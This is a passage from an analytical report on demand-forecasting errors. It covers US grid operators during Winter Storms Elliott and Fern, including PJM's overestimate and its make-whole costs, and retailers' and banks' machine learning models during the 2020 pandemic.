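At the worst point, unplanned outages that began during the storm had removed 90,500 MW of generation. Including plants already out of service, more than 127,000 MW was unavailable, or 18% of the resources expected for that winter. PJM's seasonal plan had allowed for 16,500 MW of outages, but PJM had about 46,000 MW of forced outages on the morning of 24 December.

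TVA's figures allow a rough comparison of the forecast error and the loss of generation. For 23 December, TVA expected to need about 90% of its available owned and contracted power. Demand reached 97%, which it could still have supplied. But it lost about 20% of its available power, mostly because instruments froze, and was 17 percentage points short. If demand had matched the forecast, TVA would still have been 10 points short.

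That comparison may overstate the forecast's role, because a correct forecast would not have lowered demand. It would only have given TVA an extra day to buy power, start more plants or ask customers to use less. But that day could have been valuable if it had let TVA buy power before its neighbours ran short.

Forecast accuracy did not determine which grid operators had an emergency. ISO New England forecast its peak accurately, but it lost power plants and declared an energy emergency. ERCOT underestimated demand by 8% on 22 December and 4% on the 23rd, yet its operating reserves never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares an emergency. Its plants performed much better than in 2021, which ERCOT credits partly to new protection against the cold. Bitcoin mines and other large, flexible users also cut their consumption from 1,530 MW to 130 MW at the peak.

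Santee Cooper had one of the two lowest forecast errors among balancing authorities for 24 December, but it still had to shed load that morning.

ISO New England forecast the peak accurately, but not necessarily because it had a better model. Eleven US senators had written to the operator about its inaccurate forecasts, particularly in winter, and it was adding more cities to its weather data. During Elliott it had more trouble outside the peak hours, when the Arctic air moved further east than predicted. Its accuracy at the peak is consistent with the view that load models work when conditions stay close to those in their data. But one operator's results are not enough to tell whether the milder cold or the smaller share of electric heating mattered more.

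Forecast errors may still have contributed to some of the plant failures, because a higher forecast might have led PJM to call on gas plants earlier. Of the 186 generating units in PJM that failed to start, a third were gas-fired units without enough fuel. Plants that are already running when the cold arrives also seem less likely to fail. In PJM, 70.5% of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm had an outage, compared with 45.5% of the units that had run. Part of this difference may be because rarely used plants are less reliable in any weather.

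SPP prepared in this way despite its poor load forecast. One of its teams uses past errors in similar weather to estimate how wrong the forecasts of demand, wind and plant outages could be in each hour of the coming week. On the team's advice, SPP scheduled plants that take a long time to start. SPP also committed several thousand megawatts of mainly gas-fired generation early, partly so that owners could buy fuel. Strong winds also helped, with wind farms producing 17,900 MW during the high demand of 22 December. Customers in SPP's area lost only 29 MW of supply, because of a local voltage problem.

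FERC and NERC concluded that accurate load forecasts alone could not have made up for the loss of so many plants. They recommended that balancing authorities consider starting some plants before extreme cold arrives and paying the owners' costs even if the power isn't needed.

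## Winter Storm Fern: the forecasts that were too high

Severe cold returned in January 2024 and January 2025, and grid operators did not order load shedding either time. Their demand forecasts had also improved by the second winter. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025) covers ten operators, all of which had day-ahead errors below 3% at their peaks. Their worst underestimate that month was 9.2%. The worst by any balancing authority had been 11.8% in Winter Storm Uri, 12.5% in Elliott and 14% in January 2024. Operators avoided load shedding in 2024 despite a larger error than in Elliott, which suggests that an underestimate does little damage as long as enough plants keep running.

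Several of the changes addressed weaknesses that Elliott had exposed. The main utility in one southeastern area added wind speed to its models, and the area's error at peak demand fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 1.7% in January 2024 and 0.5% a year later, though staff credited the improvement mostly to experience. SPP used two vendors for its load forecasts, ERCOT started using four weather models, and ISO New England was running 14 load models with weather data from 23 places. MISO built a model of its forecast's uncertainty. TVA had its long-term and short-term forecasters work together and reported that its error fell from 4.25% to 2.73%, although its own figures for 23 December 2022 imply an error of 6.8%.

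But January 2025 was an easier test than Elliott. In the region that includes most of PJM, the steepest 12-hour fall in temperature averaged 37°F during Elliott and 18°F in the coldest week of January 2025. Operators also had data from Elliott by then, so the improvement may be due as much to the longer record as to the new methods.

PJM had also begun taking what it called a risk-based approach to its load forecast, and the forecast was too high for a few hours in January 2025. Its largest error that month, 3.54%, came on the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday. PJM attributed the error to changes in behaviour and partial closures of schools and businesses.

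### PJM's forecast for 27 January

Winter Storm Fern brought snow, sleet and ice from Texas to the Northeast between 23 and 26 January 2026, and extreme cold followed. On 22 January, PJM forecast that demand would reach 147,347 MW at 8 a.m. on 27 January, according to its *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026). The winter record, set a year earlier, was about 143,900 MW. PJM expected demand growth since then to add about 2,000 MW, and a morning 2°F colder than the record day to add another 2,000 MW.

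Demand on 27 January peaked at 136,400 MW. The event's highest hourly demand was 139,000 MW on 29 January, with a momentary peak of 140,049 MW. Four days of newer weather data had barely changed the forecast for the 27th, whereas during Uri the errors shrank quickly as the day approached. The table compares each day's highest demand with PJM's forecast from 6 p.m. the day before and with the most that buyers bid for in the day-ahead market. Negative errors mean that PJM overestimated demand.

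| January 2026 | PJM forecast (MW) | Buyers' bids (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error of PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 137,764 | 130,348 | 134,000 | −2.8% |
| 27 | 147,242 | 137,183 | 136,400 | −7.9% |
| 28 | 144,440 | 133,187 | 136,600 | −5.7% |
| 29 | 141,425 | 135,913 | 139,000 | −1.7% |
| 30 | 141,706 | 132,636 | 138,500 | −2.3% |

The bids missed by an average of about 3,400 MW and PJM's forecast by about 5,600 MW. On the 27th the bids were within 800 MW of actual demand, which is some evidence that a better forecast was possible for that day. But buyers can leave part of their demand for the real-time market, and their bids were below PJM's forecast at every morning and evening peak from 23 to 31 January. Buyers who habitually bid low will seem more accurate in a week when PJM's forecast is too high, even if they didn't predict demand any better.

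### Temperature and closed buildings

PJM tracks an "effective temperature" that accounts for wind. On 27 January it was 6°F higher than PJM had expected five days earlier, and on 30 January it was 5°F higher than expected three days earlier. The weather forecasts were too cold throughout the week, even those made a day ahead.

By PJM's reasoning, a 2°F difference in temperature changes demand by about 2,000 MW. At that rate, the temperature error explains about 6,000 MW of PJM's nearly 11,000 MW overestimate, leaving about 5,000 MW unexplained. But the rate is uncertain. Between 21 and 22 January 2025, the effective temperature fell from 2°F to 0°F and peak demand rose by 4,600 MW, although demand on the 21st may have been low because that day followed a holiday weekend. At 2,300 MW per degree, temperature would account for the whole overestimate. A backcast with the actual temperatures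 would narrow the range.

PJM's other explanation is that schools and government offices stayed shut for longer than usual. The timing makes this hard to forecast:

- PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m.
- Schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.
- Demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m.

PJM has already chosen most of the plants it will run by the time it learns of a closure. The announcements appear in different formats and places, and a list of closed schools is difficult to convert into megawatts. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common, so demand on past snow days may be a poor guide to future demand.

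When buildings close, the same temperature produces less demand, which is a small concept shift. As in the 2020 lockdowns, a model that uses recent demand would adapt after the first day, but by then many buildings may be about to reopen. Peak demand in PJM rose by 2,600 MW between 27 and 29 January even though the effective temperature was 1°F higher. The rise could be due to buildings reopening, or to walls and floors having lost more heat after several days of cold.

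### Texas and the other regions

ERCOT also overestimated demand and has given two accounts of why. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (28 January 2026) attributes the error to closed schools and businesses and to cloud cover, which kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected.

In February, ERCOT (2026) attributed the lower-than-forecast demand to cutbacks by its large customers. It had forecast a possible peak of about 84,500 MW, assuming nobody cut back. It later estimated that oil and gas operations had used about 4,200 MW less than usual, cryptocurrency miners 4,100 MW less, and steel mills, data centres and hydrogen plants together 665 MW less. Adding these reductions to actual demand gives a peak of 84,558 MW for the morning of 26 January, almost exactly the forecast. The actual peak must therefore have been about 75,600 MW, so the forecast was about 12% too high.

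The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If warmer weather and closures also lowered demand, then demand without any of these effects would have been well above 84,558 MW, and the forecast would have been too low. The estimate for oil and gas may also include wells that froze, since most of that week's fall in US gas production was in Texas, according to PJM. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimated that demand was about 10 GW below expectations in both ERCOT and PJM, and called the evidence on large customers mixed. Some cryptocurrency sites cut their electricity use as prices rose, while some data centres in Virginia did not.

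MISO and SPP expected higher peaks than they got, though the size of the error is less clear. S&P Global reported on 23 January that SPP expected a record winter peak, and on 26 January that MISO did too. MISO (2026) gives its actual peak as 105 GW, no higher than in January 2024. Wood Mackenzie found that only New York and New England exceeded their 2025 winter peaks, so SPP did not set a record either. SPP had enough power to export some, according to Advanced Power Alliance's *Wind Output Enabled SPP Exports to Neighbors During Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

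New England was an exception. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) reports that demand peaked at 20,182 MW on 25 January, slightly above the forecast for a normal winter. That forecast was made before the winter, however, so the comparison doesn't measure the day-ahead error. The evidence is thinnest for the Southeast. PJM sold 400 MW of emergency energy to South Carolina from 31 January to 2 February, which shows that power was short there, but the sale doesn't show whether anyone had misjudged demand.

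### The same dependence with the opposite sign

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, most grid operators underestimated demand. During Fern three years later, at least two of the largest overestimated it by roughly 10 GW each, and two more probably overestimated it too. Load models can therefore share an error in either direction. Elliott's demand forecasts were too low because of a late and too-mild weather forecast, an unwarranted holiday reduction and missing heating demand. Fern's were too high because the temperature forecasts were too cold and the models did not account for building closures.

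Operators know that they depend on the same weather models. Baskin works for SPP, but his *February 2025 Cold Snap* maps those models' errors for MISO South and ERCOT. The errors during Fern may not have had a single origin. ERCOT's explanation concerns clouds over two parts of Texas, while PJM's temperature forecasts were wrong for a week. Someone would have to compare the forecasts each operator used, hour by hour, to find out whether one faulty weather forecast misled them all. The errors also do not match the pattern in tests of AI weather models, which tended to predict temperatures that were too mild during record cold.

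Closures were a second shared cause of the high forecasts. A storm that ices roads in several states shuts schools in all of them, and a load model without closures as an input cannot account for their effect on demand. Little Rock, Arkansas, which lies between the ERCOT and PJM areas, cancelled classes for a week.

When operators all overestimate demand, they have spare power and can still help a neighbour whose plants fail. MISO declared an emergency on 24 January and blamed poor generator performance, according to RTO Insider's *MISO* (2026). PJM sent MISO up to 3,000 MW that morning and up to 2,000 MW in the evening. During Elliott, by contrast, PJM had to cut its exports.

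### Had operators learned to err on the high side?

After Uri and Elliott, grid operators had good reason to prefer overestimating demand to underestimating it. PJM's risk-based approach had already produced overestimates in January 2025. ERCOT's figure of 84,500 MW did not account for the cuts in power use that cryptocurrency miners had made during Elliott and could be expected to make again, so it was closer to a cautious scenario than to a best guess.

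PJM's forecast can be explained without such caution. The old record plus the two allowances of 2,000 MW comes to 147,900 MW, slightly more than PJM forecast. A deliberate safety margin would have raised the forecast above that sum, unless the allowances already included it.

The weather forecast was probably the largest single cause of PJM's error, but it is unlikely to explain the errors everywhere. In Texas, the assumption about large customers contributed at least as much if ERCOT's later estimate is roughly right. To test for learned caution, researchers could rerun several winters of forecasts with the actual temperatures and closures. If the forecasts were still too high on cold days, that would suggest the operators were forecasting high out of caution. PJM's caution is much easier to see in its decision, made after the forecast, about how many plants to run.

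### Three days of gas for one morning

Fern arrived on a weekend, when gas is hardest to buy. To secure gas from 10 a.m. on Saturday 24 January to 10 a.m. on Tuesday 27 January, PJM had to choose plants by 9 a.m. on Friday, 95 hours before the record peak forecast for 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Many owners said their plants would have to run for 72 hours, because pipelines required steady withdrawals and the owners had to buy gas for the whole period. A plant that PJM wanted for Tuesday morning might therefore have to run all weekend.

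When PJM orders a plant to run and market prices do not cover its costs, customers pay the difference through a "make-whole" payment. Suppose a plant has bought gas at $100 per million British thermal units (Btu) and burns eight million Btu to generate one megawatt-hour, so its fuel costs $800 per MWh. It runs at 300 MW for 72 hours and sells its power at $290 per MWh, the average real-time price during the event. It spends $17.3 million on fuel, earns $6.3 million and receives a make-whole payment of $11 million. If demand had been as high as forecast and the price had averaged $400, the payment would have been $8.6 million. Overestimating demand therefore raises total make-whole payments in two ways, by bringing in more plants and by lowering the price at which they sell.

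*Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor, reports $805 million in such support to generators from 24 January to 2 February. About $704 million of it was make-whole payments. Most of the rest, $101 million, compensated plants for profitable output they gave up to follow PJM's instructions. According to PJM, nearly all of the money went to gas plants.

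### How much of the bill came from the forecast?

Romero Luna does not say how much of the $805 million was due to the forecast and how much to other reasons for starting plants early, and it can't be worked out from the daily totals. By PJM's count, 27 and 28 January, the days with the largest overestimates, account for 46% of the payments. But gas was also very expensive then, so payments on those days would have been high even with a perfect forecast. The forecast for the 27th also increased payments on the days before it, when plants were already running as part of a 72-hour commitment. The forecast's share of the total could therefore be well above or below 46%.

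Much of the early scheduling would have made sense even with a correct forecast. Plants with about 9,000 MW of capacity can no longer start reliably once the temperature falls to somewhere between 10°F and 20°F, and another 30,000 MW reach their limit between 0°F and 10°F. PJM had to start some of these plants before the cold arrived, and it also doubted that gas would be available later. In the ComEd area, around Chicago, 51 units received $247 million, and ten units elsewhere received $272 million. Together they received almost two-thirds of the total, which suggests that the terms on which particular plants buy gas mattered a great deal, although PJM might have called on fewer of them if it had expected less demand. Rerunning PJM's scheduling with the actual demand would give a proper estimate of the forecast's effect.

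Romero Luna blames the capacity rules, under which PJM pays plants for promising to be available. A plant can qualify even if it takes 48 hours to start, cannot start below 10°F or holds only one day's fuel. The monitor proposes accepting early commitments and writing down a clear process for them. Its alternative is to require plants to be able to start within the day-ahead schedule or to be already running when PJM issues an alert.

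The forecast caused other problems too. On 24 January, PJM reserved about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines for emergencies to save their fuel for the expected peaks. If operators in several regions bought gas that Friday for demand that never came, they may have bid up each other's prices. Some gas in New York and New England traded at close to $300 per million British thermal units.

Monongahela Power, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, is trying to recover $145 million in costs from Fern. It argues that PJM may have broken its own rules by scheduling gas plants early. On 26 October 2026, PJM asked FERC to dismiss the complaint (Howland, 2026, *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*).

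### The price of a shortage

The Dallas Fed analysts' estimate for Uri, $4.3 billion for about 1.2 million MWh of undelivered electricity, works out at roughly $3,600 per MWh. The plant in the example generates power for $800 per MWh. That power is worth about $290 if supply is ample and $3,600 if it prevents a power cut. With p as the chance that it prevents one, starting the plant early is worthwhile if

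3,600p + 290(1 − p) > 800,

which means a chance above about 15%. An operator that takes this seriously will prepare for more demand than it expects, and will usually turn out to have prepared for too much.

At the same value per MWh, the case for the precautions over the whole event is mixed. Their $805 million cost is 19% of the Uri estimate, so they were worth the money if they lowered the chance of a disaster on that scale by at least 19 percentage points. Preventing a smaller shortage, such as Elliott's 5,400 MW for ten hours, would be worth only about $194 million. PJM got through Elliott without shedding load, despite far more plant failures than in Fern and a forecast that was too low. But these figures exclude deaths, and PJM serves nearly twice as much demand as ERCOT, so a long blackout in PJM could cost far more than Uri did.

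The payments helped reduce outages from fuel problems, which peaked at about 1,600 MW in Fern, compared with 9,500 MW in Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's conservative scheduling for the drop. Better-prepared gas producers also deserve some credit, since output in the Northeast fell by about 5% in Fern and 30% in Elliott. Early scheduling did less to prevent equipment failures, which still took 18,000 MW out of service.

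PJM could keep the precautions and still improve its forecast by publishing its best estimate and a separate margin for risk. Others could then check each against what happens. Including the margin in the forecast makes a cautious operator look inaccurate and makes the cost of the precautions harder to see.

### What the federal review still asks for

FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, prepared with NERC and released in September 2026, covers Fern and Winter Storm Gianna, which followed it. In its announcement, FERC described strong performance and no significant disruption to gas or electricity. Plant outages were about as large as in January 2025. FERC credited early commitments, better preparation, NERC's cold-weather standards and emergency orders from the Secretary of Energy. Under one order, 39 generating units in PJM ran beyond the limits in their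 permits. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) adds that power transfers between regions were key to avoiding blackouts.

Jim Robb, the head of NERC, was less reassuring and said that several problems had "brought the system close to the edge". Yet demand in PJM on the morning of 27 January was almost 11,000 MW below the forecast, so Fern did not show whether the grid could have served the demand PJM was preparing for. The grid may soon have to serve that much, because PJM (2026) expects demand to peak at about 147,500 MW in the winter of 2026–27, almost the same as it forecast for that morning. FERC and NERC list improved load forecasting among the work that remains, along with more gas infrastructure and better coordination between the gas and electricity industries.

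## Stock and demand models in the pandemic: company accounts and surveys

Unlike grid operators, retailers seldom publish their forecasts, so outsiders cannot calculate the errors. Retailers discussed their models in 2020 in interviews, company blogs and calls with investors. Much of the other evidence comes from consultants and software firms with something to sell.

*How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) reports that Nozzle, a consultancy that helps Amazon sellers with advertising, tracked the ten most common search terms on Amazon in several countries. At the end of February 2020, pandemic goods filled these lists in less than a week, displacing phone cases and Lego. The shared surprise is easy to see in these lists, but it is much harder to find out what the retailers' own models did next.

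### Instacart's fall from 93% to 61%

Instacart's customers order groceries through an app, and its shoppers collect them from other companies' stores. Instacart can't see the shelves, so it uses a learned model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find each item. If the chance is low, the app suggests that the customer name a replacement.

Vanian (2020) interviewed Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, for *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. Vanian reports that, from mid-March, the accuracy of "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found" fell from 93% to 61%. These percentages could be the share of the model's predictions that were right or the share of ordered items that shoppers found.

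The share of ordered items that shoppers find can differ greatly from the model's accuracy. Suppose shoppers find 61 of 100 ordered items. If the model had given each item a 93% chance of being found, it was far too confident. If it had already lowered its estimate to 61% and customers ordered the items anyway, its estimate was right.

Instacart later wrote that its model had struggled to keep up with store inventories and that the gap between predicted and actual availability had grown, so the model was at least part of the problem. In the same account, the company also blamed supply disruptions and labour shortages, and it did not mention the 93% and 61% figures. The model's errors led customers to order goods that were out of stock, but they did not cause the shortages.

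By the time of that later account, the model covered more than 80,000 stores. Customers of competing chains were relying on one company's estimates, which is a form of algorithmic monoculture even though the chains had not chosen a common forecasting model.

### Amazon and Walmart

Gizmodo wrote that Amazon's predictions of sales and restocking were no longer valid, but quoted nobody from Amazon. Jenny Freshwater, Amazon's former head of forecasting, is more positive in *How Amazon Is Reinventing Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2022). She says nobody there could have anticipated the 213% rise in toilet paper sales, but that the models "reacted quickly to the new demand trend". Both statements may be true, since a model can miss the first week and catch up in the second. But the 2022 article promotes Amazon's cloud services and gives no forecast error for either week.

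Another account from Amazon describes a tool for deciding what to stock when warehouse space was short. Before the pandemic, the company used it in perhaps two countries for eight weeks a year. During the pandemic, it needed the tool in about a dozen countries all year round, and staff had to push it "to its limit". This is good evidence of strain, but not necessarily of a forecasting failure, because a warehouse can fill up even if the demand forecast is correct.

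Amazon also manually restricted what its warehouses took in. In mid-March it announced that they would accept mostly groceries, health and household goods and a few other categories. The Markup (2020) reported that by 27 March Amazon was allowing exceptions item by item. Such a restriction overrides the demand model for every product outside the listed categories.

A Walmart supply chain manager told The Verge that the recommendations from the company's ordering program were changing more often and that staff were checking them more often (*The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains*). He spoke anonymously and without permission, so he had less reason than a spokesperson to protect the company. He didn't say how far off the recommendations were.

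Souza reports in *The Supply Side* that Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, blamed the empty shelves on hoarding that nobody could forecast and on how little spare stock Walmart held. An executive speaking to investors has an interest in calling a shortage unforeseeable. His point about spare stock is more candid, because Walmart chose to hold so little.

Souza also gives figures from SupplyPike, which sells software to Walmart's suppliers and analysed data from more than 200 of them. In March 2020, the share of products in stock fell below 85% in dairy, meat, dry groceries, paper goods and several other departments. In July most of the 53 departments were below 85%, and food recovered to about 98% only in October.

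Forecast errors alone are unlikely to explain shortages that lasted this long. By July even a slow model would have had months of high sales to learn from. SupplyPike's suppliers reported that factories in China had stopped producing for the United States, and that American plants had closed or cut output for lack of parts. Ananth Raman of Harvard Business School made a similar point in the audience chat of a talk about Walmart, published by INFORMS, an operations research society. He wrote that demand was uncertain but that the deeper ambiguity was in supply and operations.

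### Bulk orders and blocked customers

Heaven describes an automated stock system that broke at a company supplying sauces and condiments to retailers in India. The company received bulk orders unlike anything its model had been trained on, and the system was "out of whack". The story comes from Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy that the company had asked for help. The account includes neither the company's name nor any figures.

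Sharma called AI "a living, breathing engine" that nobody should set up and leave unattended. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that Lan Guan of the consultancy Accenture used almost the same phrase at an event. The advice is sound, but clients call consultants when something fails, so we can't tell from the consultants' cases how many systems kept working.

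Visits to the website of the British online grocer Ocado rose to four times the previous record. Its security software, which uses machine learning to spot unusual behaviour, mistook the surge in customers for an attack and moved to block them. An Ocado spokesman told reporters that staff intervened in time (Kahn, 2020, *This is not a drill*). A company has little to gain by inventing such an embarrassing incident, although it is easier to disclose one in which staff prevented the harm.

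### How one wave of buying reaches a shared supplier

When sales suddenly double, a model that weights recent weeks heavily forecasts that the surge will last, while one that weights them lightly treats the surge as noise. Retailers place orders based on these forecasts, and a swing in customers' purchases can become a larger swing in orders to suppliers, known as the bullwhip effect.

In an invented example, three retailers buy toilet paper from one supplier, and each normally sells 100 packs a week. Each aims to have three weeks of forecast sales in stock and on order, normally 300 packs. In week 1 households stock up, and every retailer sells 200 packs. Households then use up what they stored, so each retailer's sales drop to 50 packs a week for two weeks before returning to 100. Each retailer sells 300 packs over those three weeks, the same as usual.

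Retailer A's model forecasts that next week's sales will equal this week's. Retailer B's model moves its forecast halfway towards the latest sales, and Retailer C's keeps forecasting 100. After week 1, A has 100 packs left and wants 600, so it orders 500.

| Week | Sold by each retailer | A orders | B orders | C orders | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
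| 1 | 200 | 500 | 350 | 200 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 13 | 100 | 113 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 119 | 100 | 219 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 109 | 100 | 309 |

Sales doubled, but the orders the supplier received rose to 1,050 packs, three and a half times their normal level, and then fell to a sixth of normal. If all three retailers had used A's model, the supplier would have received orders for 1,500 packs and then none for four weeks. If the supplier also plans by A's rule, it responds to the order for 1,050 packs by ordering 3,300 from the factory, eleven times the usual amount. The retailers can't help one another, because they all want extra packs in the same week and A and B both have too many the next.

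C's model does best here only because the surge was temporary. If sales had stayed at 200 a week, C's 300 packs would have lasted a week and a half instead of three weeks. Actual demand in 2020 fell between these two cases. According to SupplyPike, Walmart's food sales jumped by 40% in late March and were still up by about 10% in the summer. Instacart's orders were 500% above the previous year's when its technology chief gave an interview for the company's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*.

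Joel Beal, co-founder of the analytics firm Alloy, told The Verge about a real case similar to retailer A's. One product's sales at a large retailer rose by 40% in March, and the retailer placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer, an Alloy client, knew that demand had already collapsed. It told the retailer not to buy so much, and the retailer adjusted its order. Beal, whose firm sells the kind of data that revealed the mistake, said this was happening "over and over". He didn't name either company or give order sizes, so the amplification can't be calculated.

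Orders can also surge without any forecast error. In February 2020, before the rush of buying in the United States, Amazon was placing larger and more frequent orders for Chinese-made goods already in the country. Wiley Accounting Updates (2020) cites a *New York Times* report for this, which was based on company emails and consultants. A retailer that expects a shortage may sensibly buy early, but its suppliers see the same jump in orders as if customers were buying more.

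Demand for toilet paper rose and demand for clothes fell, so retail models underestimated the first and overestimated the second. These opposite errors did little to offset each other, because a surplus of clothes can't make up for a shortage of toilet paper. For any one product, most shops were probably wrong in the same direction.

### What surveys asked

The Bank of England published a survey with a known sample and the full questions. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, report answers from August 2020 by 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. (Six insurers also replied, too few for the Bank to count them as representative.)

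One question asked which "issues (opportunities and challenges)" the banks' existing machine learning and other data science applications had encountered as a result of Covid-19. It listed ten items, including "model performance", with answers ranging from a large negative to a large positive impact. About 35% of the banks, or roughly nine of the 26, reported a negative impact on model performance.

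That figure counts banks, and one slightly worse model may have been enough for a bank to give this answer. The Bank of England cautions in *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) that the size of the effects is unknown. The survey did not cover how older statistical models had done, and the Bank notes that traditional models needed recalibrating too. The banks also received the questions through their supervisors, which may have discouraged some from admitting failures.

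Banks use such models for tasks like assessing loans and detecting fraud, so the result may not apply to shops. It does show that trouble with learned models was fairly common in another industry in the same months. Even so, half of the banks said machine learning and data science had become more important for their future. Bholat and colleagues also warn that banks that buy the same model from one supplier could end up acting alike, but they do not report a case of this.

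MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined* draws on interviews with data science managers in retail and manufacturing, at companies including Hanesbrands, Ford and 84.51°, which analyses data for the supermarket group Kroger. The article doesn't give the number of interviews or the questions asked, so it is much weaker evidence than a survey. But all the managers said that their companies had put machine learning forecasts of demand on hold and turned from prediction to frequent reports on what was happening. One manager said that his automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well".

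### Did machine learning beat older methods?

Some consultants and suppliers reached the opposite conclusion. The consultancy Oliver Wyman claims in *Machine Learning Has Revolutionized Forecasting During COVID-19* that machine learning improved the accuracy of demand forecasts over statistical systems by about 15% before the shock and about 40% after it. The software company Blue Yonder claims in *Forecasting the New Normal*, an advertisement for a talk it gave, that its system rapidly detected changes in demand for individual products at individual locations.

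One method's advantage over another can grow while both become less accurate. Suppose a statistical model's average error rises from 20% to 50% after a shock. If machine learning's error is 15% lower than the statistical model's before the shock and 40% lower after it, machine learning's error still rises from 17% to 30%. Oliver Wyman doesn't publish the underlying errors or define the improvement, and its evidence comes from its own projects.

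Part of the gain may come from faster updating. Oliver Wyman describes a distribution company whose old process took nearly twelve months to pick up a change, because planners could not keep up with the monthly figures, while machine learning took two months. A moving average recalculated every week would also have been faster than the planners, and the companies in the MIT Sloan interviews switched to methods like this. At another client, machine learning was more accurate for 71% of 28,000 products and brought no gain for the rest.

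Oliver Wyman also concedes that no method could forecast reliably at first, and that its systems needed three to four weeks of retail data to pick up the new trends. That may be too slow, since a Walmart speaker quoted by NRF, the US retailers' association, described demand moving almost weekly from disinfectant to board games to sewing machines.

Other commentary adds little independent support. *COVID-19's Forecasting Failure, and What We've Learned* (Cornwell, 2021) repeats parts of Oliver Wyman's account nearly word for word. Bain, a rival consultancy, takes the opposite view, writing that self-learning models "often broke down". To fix this, it proposes a model whose parameters can drift over time, much like the Kalman filter in the French electricity study. Bain demonstrated the model on unemployment claims, so the demonstration isn't evidence about sales either.

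A peer-reviewed retail study could support the consultants' claim only if it ran both kinds of model on the same products, updated them equally often and reported the first weeks separately. Electricity researchers came close to this design in their forecasting competition of early 2021, where how a model adapted mattered more than whether it was a regression or a neural network.

Retail may differ, since a shop has thousands of products and often few sales of each. Someone in the Walmart chat asked whether simpler models that need less training data would do better in such a period. Raman said yes but called this "testable and hopefully publishable", so he apparently considered the question open.

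### Repairs and overrides

Instacart changed several things at once. It trained its model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, produced new estimates every hour instead of every three hours, and adjusted the model's settings. By June its metric had risen to about 85%, still below 93%. It is unclear how much of that recovery came from these changes, because the panic buying had also eased since March.

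A ten-day window may contain no observations of a product that sells rarely. Instacart's later model uses long histories again. One part estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of data, using more days and more stores for rarer products. A second part estimates how far availability over the past half-day to 30 days departs from the usual level, and a third uses the latest report from a shopper. Ziel's entry in the electricity competition combined short and long histories for the same reason. Instacart writes that the new model did better in an online experiment and cut computing costs by about 80%, but gives no accuracy figure.

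Instacart also used an override that needs no retraining. The app can hide an item if its estimated chance of being in the store is below a threshold, which Instacart can set separately for each retailer, location and category. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and after a run on pasta the model still estimates an 80% chance when the true chance is 50%. Raising the threshold for pasta to 90% hides it immediately. Customers then place fewer orders that will fail, but they also can't order the pasta that half of the stores still have.

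Other firms relied on people's judgement. The clothing company Stitch Fix uses algorithms to suggest clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send. Sales of yoga pants and similar items rose by 350% in one quarter, and its data science director credited the stylists with anticipating what customers wanted. She did not compare their choices with what the algorithms would have sent. At Amazon, Freshwater said, staff override a forecast only when they have information the model couldn't have. The manufacturer in Beal's story met that test because it knew that demand had already dropped. Someone who is guessing that a surge will end does not meet it, and Oliver Wyman is probably right that such manual adjustments are often inaccurate.

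Hanesbrands kept more than 100,000 forecasting models running but checked their unusual results at least weekly instead of monthly. More frequent checks can catch a bad order before it goes out, but they do not improve the forecast.

Many companies added new inputs:

- Amazon used case counts, other medical data and economic data, and forecast several scenarios in place of a single figure with a margin of error.
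- Ford looked at how much people were driving, air pollution and internet searches about cars. Its analytics director conceded that some of these might only move along with sales and not ahead of them.
- An unnamed company in Parcel Industry's *Responding to Supply Chain Disruptions Using AI* trained a second model to predict the first one's error, and added quarantine rules and data from other countries.
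- A client of Bain built a "panic index" from social media. Bain says it was more accurate than the sales staff's earlier estimates, which may not have been hard to beat.

None of these accounts compares the same model with and without the new inputs, as the electricity studies did with phone data.

Jay Schuren of DataRobot, which sells machine learning software, warned in Kahn's article that a model trained on data from the spring of 2020 might learn to expect more stockpiling just when households had enough toilet paper for months. He suggested keeping a second, less efficient but sturdier model for extreme events. A consumer goods manager told MIT Sloan Management Review that his company had done something similar by using its hurricane models.

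Walmart used AI to choose substitutes for sold-out groceries (Venkatesan, 2021, *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions*). A substitute reduces the effect of a forecasting error without correcting the forecast.

These repairs cannot be ranked because their results are reported in measures that cannot be converted into one another. Instacart reports a metric for items found, Oliver Wyman a relative improvement, and SupplyPike the share of products in stock. The sample also favors successful repairs, since companies whose models stayed broken have little reason to tell journalists.

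### Later shocks

Instacart reports that cancellations for missing items rose again during floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons, though less than in 2020. Abhishek Gupta, who leads demand forecasting science at Amazon, told Inside Retail that the company's forecasts for clear backpacks were repeatedly wrong, in one part of the United States after another, because Taylor Swift was on tour and fans needed bags that the stadiums would allow. The tour dates were public, but the forecasts did not account for them. Any other retailer without concert dates in its model would probably have run short of the same bags in the same cities.

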